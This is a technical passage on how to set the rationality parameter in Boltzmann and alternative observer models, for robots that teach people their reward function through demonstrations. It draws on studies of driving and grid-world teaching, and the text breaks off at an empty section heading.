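Researchers who infer rewards from people's behavior also need a value for this parameter, but few measure it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) report in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work often omits the parameter, which amounts to setting it to 1, or uses one rule-of-thumb value for every kind of feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes a fixed value as the standard approach, and proposes adjusting it to counteract people's biases.

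Researchers who simulate people know the rationality parameter because they set it themselves. Bajgar and colleagues generated demonstrations with a parameter of 2 in grid worlds, 3 in a lunar landing game and 5 in a highway driving game, then gave their learning program the same values. Real passengers have no preset value, so a robot that teaches them can't be given the parameter this way.

Because the effect of λ depends on the reward scale, a designer should check a default of 1 before using it. One way is to convert λ into the regret at which the observer's weight on a candidate falls by half:

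regret that halves the weight = ln 2 / λ

The delivery robot loses 1 point per action. With λ = 1, the observer would halve the weight of a candidate reward after seeing the robot waste 0.69 points, or about two thirds of an action, under that reward. A designer who thinks people would need to see two wasted actions should use λ = 0.35 instead.

### Choosing a value by the lesson it produces

Huang and colleagues set λ by running greedy selection with each power of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ and comparing the resulting lessons. They keep a value only if the observer's predicted belief in θ* rises by at least 0.1 between the first example and the last. Of the values they keep, they choose the one whose lesson contains the most distinct examples.

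The procedure assumes that people learn from several examples. The required rise of 0.1 rules out a λ so low that a whole lesson barely changes the observer's beliefs, or so high that the first example leaves almost no room for improvement.

How much this narrows the choice depends on the margins. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and every example has the same margin m against each wrong one. In a lesson of ten examples, the belief rises by at least 0.1 between the first example and the last only if λm is between about 0.47 and 9.1. The upper limit is about 19 times the lower one, so only one or two powers of ten are suitable values for λ.

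The worked case of the delivery robot, with environments E1, E2 and E3, shows how the rule can end in a tie. The table gives the results of applying the rule to lessons of up to ten examples, with repeats allowed.

| λ | Belief in θ* after the first example | Belief after ten examples | Distinct examples | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.336 | 0.355 | 1 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.355 | 0.543 | 2 | Yes |
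| 1 | 0.468 | above 0.999 | 2 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.576 | above 0.999 | 1 | Yes |
| 100 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 1 | No |

The values 0.1 and 1 both lead to lessons made of E2 and E3, and Huang and colleagues don't say how to break a tie. But a person modeled with 0.1 is still close to undecided after ten examples, while a person modeled with 1 is nearly certain.

Unlike a fixed default, the rule adapts to the units of the reward, as long as the range tested still includes the matching λ.

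However, the rule uses no data from people, and its result depends on factors unrelated to them: the designer's list of environments, the candidate rewards, the limit of ten examples, and the true reward, because the rule uses belief in θ*. A manufacturer that sells an aggressive and a defensive car could end up with a different λ for each, although the same passenger might ride in both.

Powers of ten are also far apart. If the value that best describes people lies halfway between two of them on a logarithmic scale, each is off by a factor of about 3.2.

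### Fitting the parameter to people's judgments

Psychologists who study how people interpret actions usually fit the rationality parameter, β, to data. In one set of experiments, for example, people watched an animated alien move through a maze. When the animation paused, each participant picked the alien's most likely goal, then rated the other goals against it on a nine-point scale from "equally likely" to "extremely unlikely". The psychologists rescaled each person's ratings to sum to 1 and averaged them across the 16 participants. They then calculated the model's predictions at many values of β and looked for the value whose predictions correlated best with the averages.

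They ran three experiments of this kind, and the best value differed between them by a factor of ten.

| Participants' task | Best-fitting model | Fitted β | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the goals while the alien is on its way | The goal can change | 2.0 | 0.98 |
| Rate, in hindsight, what the goal was earlier | The goal can change | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Predict the alien's route from a new starting point | The alien can have a subgoal | 5.0 | 0.97 |

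The psychologists suggest several reasons for this spread. In the second experiment, they told participants that scientists were not sure how the aliens decide where to go, which may have led people to expect noisier behavior. Judging in hindsight may also be harder. In the third experiment, the aliens' paths were less noisy, so the parameter could be set for a more deterministic alien. The parameter seems to depend on the task and the instructions as well as the person, so a robot maker can't simply reuse a value from a study of mazes.

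The fitted value also depends on the rest of the model. In the first experiment, the model in which the alien had a single fixed goal fit best at β = 0.5, compared with β = 2 for the model in which the goal could change. The fixed-goal value was lower because detours had to be treated as noise. A similar error could occur in teaching if passengers consider a reward that is missing from the designer's list. Their opinions would then look less responsive to the listed rewards than they are, and the fitted λ might be too low.

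Even a very high correlation is weak evidence for the exact value. In the third experiment, almost any β of 2 or more fit the ratings well. One reason may be that the psychologists standardized the model's log odds before comparing them with people's ratings, which gave the log odds the same average and spread whatever their original size. For a Boltzmann observer with two equally likely candidates and the soft likelihood, standardizing would remove λ completely, because λ only multiplies the log odds.

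Fitting one λ to people's average belief can mislead too. Suppose half the participants have λ = 0.2 and half have λ = 5, and all start undecided between two rewards. After an example with a margin of 1, their average belief in the true reward is 0.77, which matches a single person with λ = 1.2. Once further examples bring the total margin to 3, the average is 0.82, which matches λ = 0.5. The estimated λ falls during the lesson although no one's λ has changed, and neither estimate describes any participant.

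Huang's driving study collected ratings that could be used for a similar fit. In each of six test environments, participants saw four trajectories and rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that each one matched the car's driving style. Huang used these ratings to compare observer models, and the predictions of the five approximate models correlated with the average ratings at only 0.34 to 0.40, far below the correlations in the maze experiments. With a fit this weak, the best λ could depend heavily on factors the model leaves out.

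### Other explanations for the same answers

Even if the Boltzmann model is right, a person's answers depend on more than λ. With the soft likelihood, the log odds of the true reward against a wrong candidate are

ln [P(θ*) / P(θ)] = ln (prior odds) + λ D(θ)

where D(θ) is the total margin so far. If the person's log odds are plotted against the total margin, the points lie on a straight line. Its slope is λ, and its height at zero margin reflects the prior.

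A single answer can't determine both λ and what the person believed before the lesson. Suppose that after E2, which has a margin of 2 against candidate A, someone considers A one fifth as likely as the true reward. If they considered the two equally likely before the lesson, λ is ln 5 / 2, or 0.80. If they already considered A only half as likely, λ is ln 2.5 / 2, or 0.46. The designer can tell which explanation is right by also asking the same person before the lesson, or after examples with different total margins.

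A fit can only find the product of λ and the reward scale, because D(θ) is in the designer's units. This does no harm as long as the robot teaches with the same list of candidates. According to *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, a wrong temperature makes a machine misjudge the scale of the rewards it infers. A machine that is free to choose the scale can offset an error in λ and still get the trade-offs right. A teaching robot works from a fixed list and cannot adjust the scale, so the same error makes it mispredict what the observer believes.

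*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) calls the scale ambiguity unproblematic because rescaling a reward leaves the order of preferences unchanged, but the scale does affect a Boltzmann observer. The paper also proves a more basic limit, that nobody can infer a person's reward from behavior without assuming something about how the person plans. Similarly, a teacher can infer a passenger's beliefs from the passenger's answers only by assuming something about how people turn beliefs into answers.

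Suppose people understate their convictions, so that the log odds they report are η times the log odds they hold. The slope of the line is then ηλ, and asking more questions about the lesson cannot separate η from λ. Measuring η requires a different kind of question. For instance, the designer could tell a participant that a robot is nine times as likely to avoid mud as to ignore it, then ask how likely the robot is to take the detour. The participant doesn't have to learn anything from a trajectory, so any shortfall from 90 percent reflects how they answer.

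Guessing is easier to separate from λ. Suppose two people answer two-option questions after seeing examples with a total margin of 2 against the wrong option. The first has λ = 1 and chooses each option with the probability they assign to it, which makes them right 88 percent of the time. The second has λ = 5 and is practically certain of the right answer, but loses concentration and guesses on 24 percent of the questions, so they are also right 88 percent of the time. If the robot doubles the total margin to 4, the first person improves to 98 percent and the second stays at 88. A model of the answers therefore needs a separate parameter for guessing, and the test needs questions at several margins.

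### Estimating the parameter for one person

People probably differ in λ, so a robot might try to estimate it for each passenger. Ghosal and colleagues do this for people who give feedback to a machine. In a calibration phase, they hand the person a known reward function and ask for demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops that serve it. They then choose the parameter that makes the person's actual choices most probable:

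β̂ = the value of β that maximizes β r(c) − ln Σ exp(β r(c′))

where r(c) is the known reward of the person's choice and the sum runs over all the available choices. With several answers, these terms add up. Suppose someone compares ten pairs of trajectories that each differ by 1 point and picks the better one eight times. The best estimate is the β at which the model predicts 80 percent correct answers, which is ln 4, or 1.39.

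Ghosal and colleagues concede that it may be hard to get a person to adopt a given reward function and act on it. They chose the method because it is simple and let them test whether a good estimate is useful. They note that one could instead average over the rewards the person might have.

A robot that teaches its own reward knows θ* and every example it has shown, so it can calculate the margins without asking anyone to pretend to have a particular preference. It can then test the passenger and fit λ to the answers, although it still needs a prior and an estimate of the answering noise.

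The small number of answers is a bigger obstacle. With six questions, as many as Huang had test environments, the person with λ = 1 who is right 88 percent of the time has a 47 percent chance of getting them all right. No finite λ then fits best, because a higher value always makes a perfect score more probable. The robot would therefore treat this moderately imprecise person as an exact-inference observer and show them subtle examples.

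A robot can limit such errors by starting from a range of plausible values and letting a few answers shift it only slightly. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which introduces an interface for collecting different kinds of human feedback, suggests using measured values as starting points for later estimates and adjusting the estimate to the task, the type of feedback and the progress of training. If a passenger's λ changed during a lesson, each margin would be weighted by the λ at that moment, and the order of the examples would matter after all. Alternatively, the robot can use test answers to correct its estimate of the passenger's beliefs directly, as some rival observer models do.

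### Observers who are half or twice as sharp

Huang simulated the effect of a wrong λ by keeping the lessons the same and giving the simulated observers half or twice the λ that the robot had assumed. For the models in which an observer rules out a candidate beyond a fixed tolerance, Huang halved or doubled the tolerance.

The blunter observers learned almost nothing from any lesson, and their belief in the true reward stayed close to zero. The sharper observers generally did well with every lesson planned for an approximate observer who compares either rewards or the physical distance between trajectories. They failed to learn from the random lesson or from the single example planned for an exact-inference observer.

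The two errors have different effects because of the shape of the belief formula. Suppose again that there are 1,000 candidates and every example has the same margin m against each of the 999 wrong ones. The observer gives θ* a probability above one half only when λ times the total margin exceeds ln 999, about 6.9. If the robot assumes λm = 1, ten examples bring this product to 10.

| True λ, compared with the assumed one | λ × total margin after ten examples | Belief in θ* |
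|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 | 0.13 |
| The same | 10 | 0.96 |
| Twice | 20 | above 0.999 |

The robot's planned lesson ends a little above the point where the observer's belief rises steeply. An observer sharper than the robot assumed would end with only slightly higher belief, but a blunter one would not get past the steep part. For an observer half as sharp as assumed to reach a belief of at least 0.5, the robot has to plan a lesson that brings its assumed observer to 0.999. Under the same assumptions, this takes 14 examples instead of 10.

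The simulation gave the blunter observers only lessons planned for someone else. It therefore measures how much that mismatch reduces learning, although Huang describes these observers as less teachable. With the soft likelihood, halving λ has exactly the same effect as halving every margin, so the robot can compensate by showing every example twice. Twenty examples would bring the blunter observer in the table to the same 0.96. How much a longer lesson would help real people depends on whether repeated evidence adds up for them as it does in the model.

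In a given lesson where the robot behaves optimally, a higher λ never lowers the observer's belief in θ*, because it can only shrink the weights of the wrong candidates. People therefore end up at least as convinced as the robot predicts if it underestimates λ. Overestimating λ may lead the robot to stop teaching too soon, because people end up at most as convinced as it predicts.

Underestimating λ can still produce a lesson with worse examples. The next table uses the delivery robot case again. Each row is a lesson of four examples that greedy selection picks for an assumed λ, and the last three columns give the observer's belief in θ* when the true λ is 0.1, 1 or 10.

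| Assumed λ | Lesson | True λ = 0.1 | True λ = 1 | True λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | E2 four times | 0.408 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | E2 three times, E3 once | 0.415 | 0.816 | above 0.999 |
| 1 | E2 twice, E3 twice | 0.415 | 0.936 | above 0.999 |
| 10 | E1 four times | 0.342 | 0.427 | 0.965 |

If the robot assumes a value ten times too low for an observer with λ = 1, the observer's belief in the true reward is 0.816 instead of 0.936. Assuming a value ten times too high lowers that belief far more, because the robot keeps showing E1, whose tiny margins barely change it. A value 100 times too low is nearly as bad as one ten times too high, because the robot then shows only E2, which leaves even a very sharp observer undecided between candidate B and the true reward.

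If only a range for λ is known and the goal is to guarantee the highest possible belief, the robot should plan for the lowest value in the range, because the observer with that value always ends up least convinced. This is sensible if the range is fairly narrow. If the range extends down to 0.01, the robot would be planning for an observer who learns almost nothing from any short lesson, and the lesson would be worse for everyone else. In the table, the lesson planned for λ = 1 does at least as well as the others for all three observers, to three decimal places.

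In Huang's simulations, setting λ wrong by a factor of two was enough to ruin the lessons. A search over powers of ten can easily miss the right value by more than that, so the λ used in the user study may have been far from the participants' own. A poor result for one of the Boltzmann lessons would therefore not by itself show that the form of the model is wrong.

### Machines that misjudge how rational people are

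More researchers have studied errors in the rationality parameter for the reverse problem, in which a machine infers rewards from people. They too find that overestimating it usually does more harm than underestimating it.

Ghosal and colleagues simulated people giving feedback in grid worlds where the color of each square determined its reward. The machine interpreted the feedback using a rationality parameter set to the default of 1, a value fitted in a calibration phase, or the true value. They measured how much reward the machine would lose by acting on the reward it inferred. When the feedback was much noisier than the default implies, the default did much worse than the fitted value, which did nearly as well as the true one. Assuming too low a value lost less reward than assuming too high a value, so they advise anyone without a good estimate to guess low.

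They explain this result partly by the effect of human mistakes. If a person's choice scores 2 points below the best option under the true reward, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−2β). That is 0.14 for β = 1 but only 0.00005 for β = 5, so a machine whose β is too high nearly rules out the true reward after one mistake. A high β also concentrates the machine's belief on a few rewards, which makes it confident in its wrong inferences.

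Ghosal and colleagues also argue that a low β is safe with people who never make mistakes, because the true reward then has the highest likelihood whatever β is. Their proof leaves out the normalizing constant, and the claim is false when the constant is included. The delivery robot's detour, for example, was more likely under a mud penalty of 6 than under the true penalty of 3. The argument does hold for the soft likelihood, so it fits a robot teaching observers who ignore normalization better than it fits the machines it was written for.

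Results with real feedback agreed with the simulations, though only seven people took part. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The demonstration controls were deliberately slippery, which made demonstrating harder than comparing. Fitting β on four of the reward functions improved what the machine inferred about the fifth from demonstrations, but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

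Fitting also helped with some simulated people who made systematic rather than random errors, such as those who undervalued later rewards. It did not help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. For them, the best β varied more between reward functions, so a value measured on one was less useful for predicting the best value on another. Similarly, a λ measured while a passenger learns about one car might not transfer to another car, even if both use the same units.

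With little data, setting the rationality parameter too low can work better than using its true value. Bajgar and colleagues created grid-world experts with four levels of rationality, from random to optimal. Their program learned from each expert while assuming each of the four levels, with 30 random seeds. With a single demonstration, it did best when it assumed a less rational expert than the real one. With 7 or 15 demonstrations, the correct value explained the behavior better. Overall, a slight underestimate still seemed safer than an overestimate. The researchers leave estimating the parameter together with the rewards to future work.

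These results apply only partly to teaching, where the parameter is used differently. A machine that learns from people uses β to interpret what they do, so a wrong β directly distorts its conclusions. A teaching robot uses λ only to choose examples and predict their effect, and the passenger interprets those examples with their own λ. The robot also makes no mistakes under its own reward, so a passenger with a high λ has no errors to misread unless the robot exaggerates. Overestimating the parameter is harmful in both problems, but in teaching it does harm by making lessons too short or too subtle.

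The closest parallel is an experiment by Ghosal and colleagues in which the machine also used β to choose what feedback to request. They gave it the correct values for choosing feedback and the default for interpreting it, or the other way round. In one setting, the simulated people were far more reliable at comparisons (β = 10) than at demonstrations (β = 0.1). Having the correct values for choosing feedback mattered a great deal there, even though the default of 1 was too low for comparisons. Underestimating someone's reliability can thus lead a machine to pass over the kind of feedback that person gives best. Similarly, a robot that underestimates λ may pass over subtle examples that its passenger would have understood. If passengers judge braking more accurately than lane changes, a single λ will be too low for braking and too high for lane changes.

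## Other ways to model an imprecise observer

The Boltzmann model assumes that people judge a robot's behavior by regret, so measuring λ carefully helps little if they don't. They might ignore small shortfalls in reward, or compare how two trajectories look instead of how much reward they earn. Huang and colleagues varied how observers treat small shortfalls and what they compare, producing five models of an imprecise observer, including the Boltzmann model. Lee and colleagues later built another, a particle filter that learns from inequalities on the reward weights instead of regrets.

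The delivery robot's two-action detour shows how the models differ. The observer again starts by considering mud penalties of 0, 1.9, 3 and 6 equally likely. Under these penalties, the detour has regrets of 2, 0.1, 0 and 0, respectively.

### A fixed tolerance

The simplest rival replaces the exponential with a threshold τ:

likelihood = 1 if d(θ) ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

With τ = 0.5, the detour rules out a penalty of 0 and leaves the other three equally credible. Setting τ to zero gives the exact-inference observer.

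A threshold observer registers only whether a margin exceeds τ. If τ is 0.5, margins of 0.6 and 60 have the same effect, and a margin of 0.4 has none, however many examples repeat it. The best example is the one that gives the most remaining candidates a margin above τ.

In the worked case with environments E1, E2 and E3, if the threshold τ is 0.5, E1 rules out neither wrong candidate, E2 rules out A, and E3 rules out B. The observer is then certain of the true reward, whereas the Boltzmann observer with λ = 1 gives it a probability of only 0.736. With τ = 0.05, E1 alone rules out both wrong candidates. With τ = 1.8, no example in the list can rule out B, because its largest margin is 1.5.

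A tolerance also allows exaggeration. The exaggerated four-action detour loses 1 point under the true reward and 4 under a mud-free rival, so an observer with τ = 1.2 rules out only the rival.

### Comparing how trajectories look

Huang and colleagues also considered an observer who can't tell similar-looking trajectories apart. For each candidate, this observer imagines the robot's best trajectory and measures how far it is from the one shown:

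distance = (1/T) × sum over time of ‖position under the candidate − position shown‖

where T is the number of time steps and ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two positions. The distance can replace regret in either the threshold or the exponential. Huang chose it because it approximates how people judge the similarity of objects' locations. If the trajectories have different lengths, the program must first align them in time.

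Suppose the mud is on the square between the robot and its goal, and the detour runs through the row above. After alignment, the detour and the direct route are 0.6 squares apart on average. The direct route is best under penalties of both 0 and 1.9, so this observer treats those two penalties identically. With an exponential and λ = 1 per square, its belief becomes 0.18 in each of them and 0.32 in each of the two higher penalties. A threshold of half a square rules out both low penalties.

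Regret and visual distance can disagree widely. Suppose a small robot drives 20 meters along a line where mud meets gravel. It loses 3 points per meter on mud and 1 on gravel, so it drives just on the gravel side. A wrong candidate reward swaps the two penalties, so its best path runs 20 centimeters away, on the mud. The shown path has a regret of 40 under that candidate, so the Boltzmann observer practically rules the candidate out. An observer who tolerates differences of up to half a meter between paths would keep it. A real person would probably see which surface the wheels were on, but the distance formula includes only the robot's position.

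The opposite happens when two very different routes are almost equally good. Suppose the robot can pass a building on either side. One side is muddy, the other is clean but takes two extra actions, and the routes are five squares apart on average. The robot takes the clean route. Under a candidate mud penalty of 1.9, that route's regret is only 0.1, so a Boltzmann observer leaves the candidate 90 percent of its weight. An observer who compares positions, with λ = 1 per square, leaves it less than 1 percent.

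The observer model changes which examples the robot should show. A Boltzmann teacher avoids nearly balanced choices, but a teacher using visual distance can use them as long as the options look different. The visual-distance teacher assumes that people have imprecise eyesight but plan perfectly. For example, to reject a penalty of 1.9, the passenger would have to know that this penalty makes the muddy side better by a tenth of a point.

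Visual distance has the practical advantage that the designer doesn't have to choose a reward scale, because multiplying all of a candidate's weights by ten doesn't change its best trajectory. But if several trajectories tie for best, the distance depends on which one the program picks. Under the zero reward, all trajectories tie, so the distance is arbitrary.

In Huang and colleagues' simulations, lessons planned for an observer who compares positions (visual distance) also worked well for most of the other simulated observers. Planning with visual distance and a threshold also taught people best in the driving study. Huang later simulated observers who ignored one of the robot's features, such as acceleration. In half of the environments chosen for teaching, the best trajectory under these observers' version of the true reward differed from the robot's, so exact-inference observers rejected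 even the best candidate available to them. All the lessons became much less effective, but the one planned with visual distance and a threshold held up slightly better than the rest.

### Noticing only the strategy

An even coarser observer notices only what kind of maneuver the robot makes. Huang and colleagues sorted the driving environments into four classes with two strategies each. When merging, the robot can go in front of the other car or behind it. When a slower car is ahead, the robot can stay behind or pass, and when tailgated, it can change lanes or speed up. The fourth class contains the environments where the other car doesn't matter.

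The distance between two trajectories is zero if they follow the same strategy and infinite otherwise. An infinite distance rules out a candidate reward under either a threshold or an exponential, so the two versions are the same model, with no parameter to set. If the car merges behind another vehicle, the observer rejects every candidate that would have made it merge in front, but learns nothing about which of the rest is correct. The most informative environment is one where few of the remaining candidates would have led to the strategy shown.

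Huang and colleagues point out that this leaves out differences between cars that follow the same strategy. One car might merge close behind another vehicle while a second leaves a wide gap, and a passenger could form very different impressions of how each drives.

For the delivery robot, the strategies could be "through the mud" and "around it". The table compares the observers after the single two-action detour.

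| Observer | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1.9 | Penalty 3 (true) | Penalty 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, λ = 1 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Exact inference | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Regret with threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Visual distance, λ = 1 per square | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Visual distance with threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Strategy | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

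Only the observers who use regret and allow for imprecision still consider 1.9 a serious possibility.

### A particle filter over rewards

Lee and colleagues originally modeled people as exact-inference observers. *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) explains why this failed once the robot began testing people during the lesson. Suppose someone watches the two-action detour, which implies that the mud penalty is at least 2 points. In a test, they then predict that the robot will drive through mud to save two actions, which implies that they think the penalty is at most 2. The demonstration rules out candidate penalties of 0 and 1.9, and the answer rules out the other two, 3 and 6, so an exact model has no candidates left.

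A particle filter represents the person's opinion as a large set of candidate rewards, called particles, each with a weight for how strongly the person believes in it. Lee and colleagues scale each particle's reward weights to length 1, which also excludes the zero reward. With three features, every particle is then a point on the surface of a sphere. The filter compares the shown trajectory with another that the person might have expected, and turns the comparison into an inequality. A particle x has its weight multiplied by a factor proportional to

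1 if μᵀx ≥ 0, and exp(κμᵀx) if μᵀx < 0

Here μ is a direction of length 1 that points toward the rewards satisfying the inequality, and μᵀx is its dot product with x, which ranges from −1 to 1. All rewards that satisfy the inequality are equally credible, and the credibility of the others falls exponentially away from its boundary. The exponential part comes from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell curve adapted to a sphere, and κ sets how sharply it falls. Lee and colleagues describe the two parts as meeting at the boundary, but the constants printed in the paper seem to leave a twofold jump there.

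In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency (Supplementary Material)*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni set κ to 2, which they say gave "the right signal-to-noise ratio" when they observed the updates. They did not fit κ to people's answers. Lee suggests that future work could tune it for a population or for each person.

With κ = 2, the detour multiplies the weight of penalty 0 by 0.17 and that of penalty 1.9 by 0.96. The beliefs become 0.05, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.32, almost the same as the Boltzmann observer's. The contradictory test answer then changes them to 0.07, 0.39, 0.31 and 0.23. The filter now assigns the highest probability to a penalty just below 2, which is a sensible guess about someone who has seen the detour but would not have taken it.

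However, the same κ describes both how much a person learns from a demonstration and how reliably their test answers reveal what they think. Someone who learns slowly but answers carefully, or learns quickly but answers carelessly, would need two different values.

### How the filter relates to the Boltzmann model

Lee and colleagues do not connect their likelihood to regret, but a short derivation, which is not in their paper, shows how the two are related. Let Δ be the feature totals of the shown trajectory minus those of the comparison trajectory, and let L be the length of Δ. The direction μ is then Δ/L. Since reward is a weighted sum of features,

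μᵀx = [R(shown; x) − R(comparison; x)] / L

If x violates the inequality, the comparison trajectory earns more under x, and the numerator is minus the shortfall of the shown one. The particle's weight is therefore multiplied by

exp(−(κ/L) × shortfall)

If the comparison is the best trajectory under x, the shortfall is the regret. For a fixed comparison trajectory, the filter thus makes a Boltzmann update with

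λ = κ / L

on rewards scaled to length 1. The remaining constants are the same for every particle and cancel when the weights are rescaled, so the filter behaves like the soft likelihood and not the normalized one.

Dividing by L removes part of the advantage of large margins. The two-action detour around one mud patch has one fewer mud entry and two more actions than the direct route, so L is √5, or about 2.24. With two patches on the direct route and a four-action detour, every shortfall and L double. The filter therefore reduces the weight of a zero mud penalty to 0.17 in both cases, while a Boltzmann observer with λ = 1 reduces it to 0.14 with one patch and 0.02 with two.

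A candidate reward still loses more weight the more strongly its trade-off conflicts with the inequality. A reward with no penalty for mud loses much more weight than one with a penalty of 1.9. But μᵀx can't go below −1, so with κ = 2 a single inequality always leaves a candidate at least 14 percent of its weight. A Boltzmann example has no such limit, because the difference in reward between its options can be any size.

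A demonstration can also produce several inequalities, one for each trajectory the person might have expected. The filter multiplies their effects, so the scaled shortfalls add up, whereas regret uses only the largest shortfall, the one against the candidate's best trajectory.

### New candidates during the lesson

In Huang and colleagues' model, the 1,000 candidate rewards stay fixed throughout the lesson and only their probabilities change. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lee, Admoni and Simmons argue that fixing the candidates makes the result sensitive to the initial sample and may slow convergence to the true reward. A thousand candidates with five weights each are about as sparse as a grid with four values per weight. Few of them will be close to the true reward, so the robot gains little by showing examples that would distinguish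 between more similar rewards.

The particle filter can replace its candidate rewards. It estimates how many particles carry significant weight using the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Four particles with equal weights count as four, but if one holds 97 percent of the weight, they count as barely more than one. When this number falls too low, the filter draws a new set by copying particles in proportion to their weights and moving each copy slightly at random. The new set is densest among the rewards the person probably believes in.

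Sometimes a test answer contradicts nearly every particle. The filter detects this from the total weight before rescaling, which a Boltzmann observer discards. If the total is too low, the filter resets by adding new particles drawn mainly from the rewards that fit the answer. Lee and colleagues took this idea from robots that track their own position and must start over after someone moves them.

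When the program replaces candidates, it has to work out how the robot would behave under each new reward. To keep the lesson running in real time, Lee and colleagues computed the best behavior for 2,500 rewards in advance and matched every particle to the nearest one. Their predictions therefore also rely on a fixed list, although 2,500 points on the surface of a sphere are far denser than 1,000 points in five dimensions. Because the particles move, no candidate stays fixed at θ*, so a teacher could not simply maximize the belief in θ* as Huang's program does.

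### A test of the whole teaching loop

Lee and colleagues used the filter in an online study with 68 people in each of three groups. Participants learned about two small grid worlds. In the delivery world, the robot avoided mud and collected a reward for recharging. In the skateboard world, moving with a skateboard or along a marked path earned reward, so the robot had to weigh the walk to the skateboard against the ride to the goal. Abstract shapes and colors hid what the objects were. After each lesson, participants predicted the robot's path in six new environments.

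One group saw only demonstrations that the program had chosen in advance. A second group also took a test after each part of the lesson and learned whether their answers were right. The third group had the full loop, in which a wrong answer led to another demonstration and more tests until they answered correctly. The researchers ran the full-loop group first so that they could match the median number of demonstrations and tests across all groups, which was 11 in the delivery world and 22 in the skateboard world.

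| Average regret of participants' predictions | Both worlds | Delivery | Skateboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Tests and feedback added | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Full loop | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The full loop reduced regret by 43 percent compared with demonstrations alone, a significant difference (p = 0.027) that came mostly from the skateboard world. The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others. When Lee and colleagues scored each prediction as right or wrong, they found no significant differences.

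The study tests the whole loop, not the filter's likelihood on its own. The full-loop group differed from the first group in the observer model, the tests, the feedback and the extra demonstrations, and its members practiced the skill that the final test measured. A loop with the same tests and a Boltzmann observer might have worked just as well, but the study did not include one.

Another result from Lee casts doubt on how the filter handles wrong answers. A separate group of 68 people saw no demonstrations but could look at the exact reward weights throughout the test. Their average regret was 0.66, far worse than after the full loop. People can evidently know the reward and still mispredict the robot because they plan badly. The filter cannot represent planning errors, so it treats every wrong answer as evidence that the person has misjudged the reward.

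### One new inequality at a time

Lee and colleagues try to choose demonstrations that add one new inequality at a time, as when the robot shows E2 and then E3. They take the idea from educational researchers, who recommend material neither too easy nor too hard for what the learner currently knows. An example like E1 doesn't fit this plan because it bounds the penalty for mud from both sides at once.

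Their 2022 method introduced the features in stages. In the delivery world, demonstrations could first be about mud and actions, then about recharging and actions, and finally about all three. Within each stage, the program sampled rewards that the person might believe and computed the path the person would expect under each one. It then chose the demonstration that most reduced the set of possible rewards, so only the introduction of features was gradual.

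Using the person's likely expectations avoids comparing the robot's path with paths the person is unlikely to think of. Standard inverse reinforcement learning can make such comparisons because it uses paths that differ from the robot's by one action and then continue optimally. Lee and colleagues give the example of a path that starts to go around the mud and then goes through it anyway, which no reward in the delivery world would make a robot do.

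They tested both ideas on 212 people. Introducing features in stages had no significant effect, perhaps because each world had only three features. Choosing demonstrations by what the person would expect made no significant difference overall. It raised the share of correct predictions on hard tests from 37 to 44 percent but lowered it on easy ones from 90 to 83 percent, and participants reported more mental effort.

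An earlier experiment described by Lee compared gradual sequencing more directly with showing the most informative examples throughout. Each of 108 people saw five demonstrations per task. Some saw them in order of increasing information, some in the reverse order, and the rest saw only highly informative ones. The groups did about equally well overall, but those who had seen only highly informative demonstrations did best on the hardest tests. The experiment was an imperfect test of gradual teaching because its measure of information ignored what the person already knew, so a demonstration shown twice in a row would have counted as equally informative both times.

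"Most informative" also means something different for a Boltzmann observer. In these experiments, the most informative demonstrations were the ones that left the fewest rewards still possible, often because the robot's choice was nearly balanced. A Boltzmann teacher already tends to move from clear-cut choices to subtle ones, but it would start with an example that combined mud, recharging and a long detour if the margins were large enough. Neither the Boltzmann model nor the particle filter limits how much a person can take in from one example, so a designer who wants smaller steps has to add that limit to the lesson plan.

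## What the tests with people found

Huang and colleagues planned a driving lesson for each of their observer models and gave the lessons to people. A lesson should teach people well if its model describes them accurately. Lessons based on regret, including the one for the Boltzmann observer, did worst on average. The best lesson came from the model that combines visual distance with a threshold, but even that lesson did not clearly beat randomly chosen examples until the researchers made it cover every driving strategy.

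### How the driving study worked

The researchers recruited 191 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and gave each of them only one of six lessons, because all six taught the same reward and one would have interfered with another. They planned one lesson for an exact-inference observer and five for imprecise observers. Four of the imprecise observers combine regret or visual distance with a threshold or an exponential, and the fifth notices only the car's strategy.

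Participants watched the car in one environment at a time, in the order the program had picked. At the end, they had to name the car's two possible goals, merging right and driving forward. The researchers excluded the 30 people who answered wrongly, which left 161, or about 27 per lesson.

People find it hard to drive in any style but their own, so the researchers tested whether participants could recognize the car's behavior. They used six new environments, one for each strategy that involves the other car. In each environment, participants saw four trajectories, picked the one that best matched the car's driving style, and rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that each trajectory matched. Two trajectories followed the correct strategy and two followed the other one. The researchers made sure that the wrong options scored clearly lower under the true reward, so that the four would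 not look too similar.

The confidence score for each answer was the participant's confidence in the chosen trajectory, made negative if the choice was wrong. Someone who guesses among the four options with a constant confidence of 4 would average −2. Someone who always recognizes the strategy, but guesses between the two trajectories that follow it, would average 0. In the published chart, the averages for all the lessons lie between −2.5 and 1.5, well below the maximum of 7.

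### Which lessons taught best

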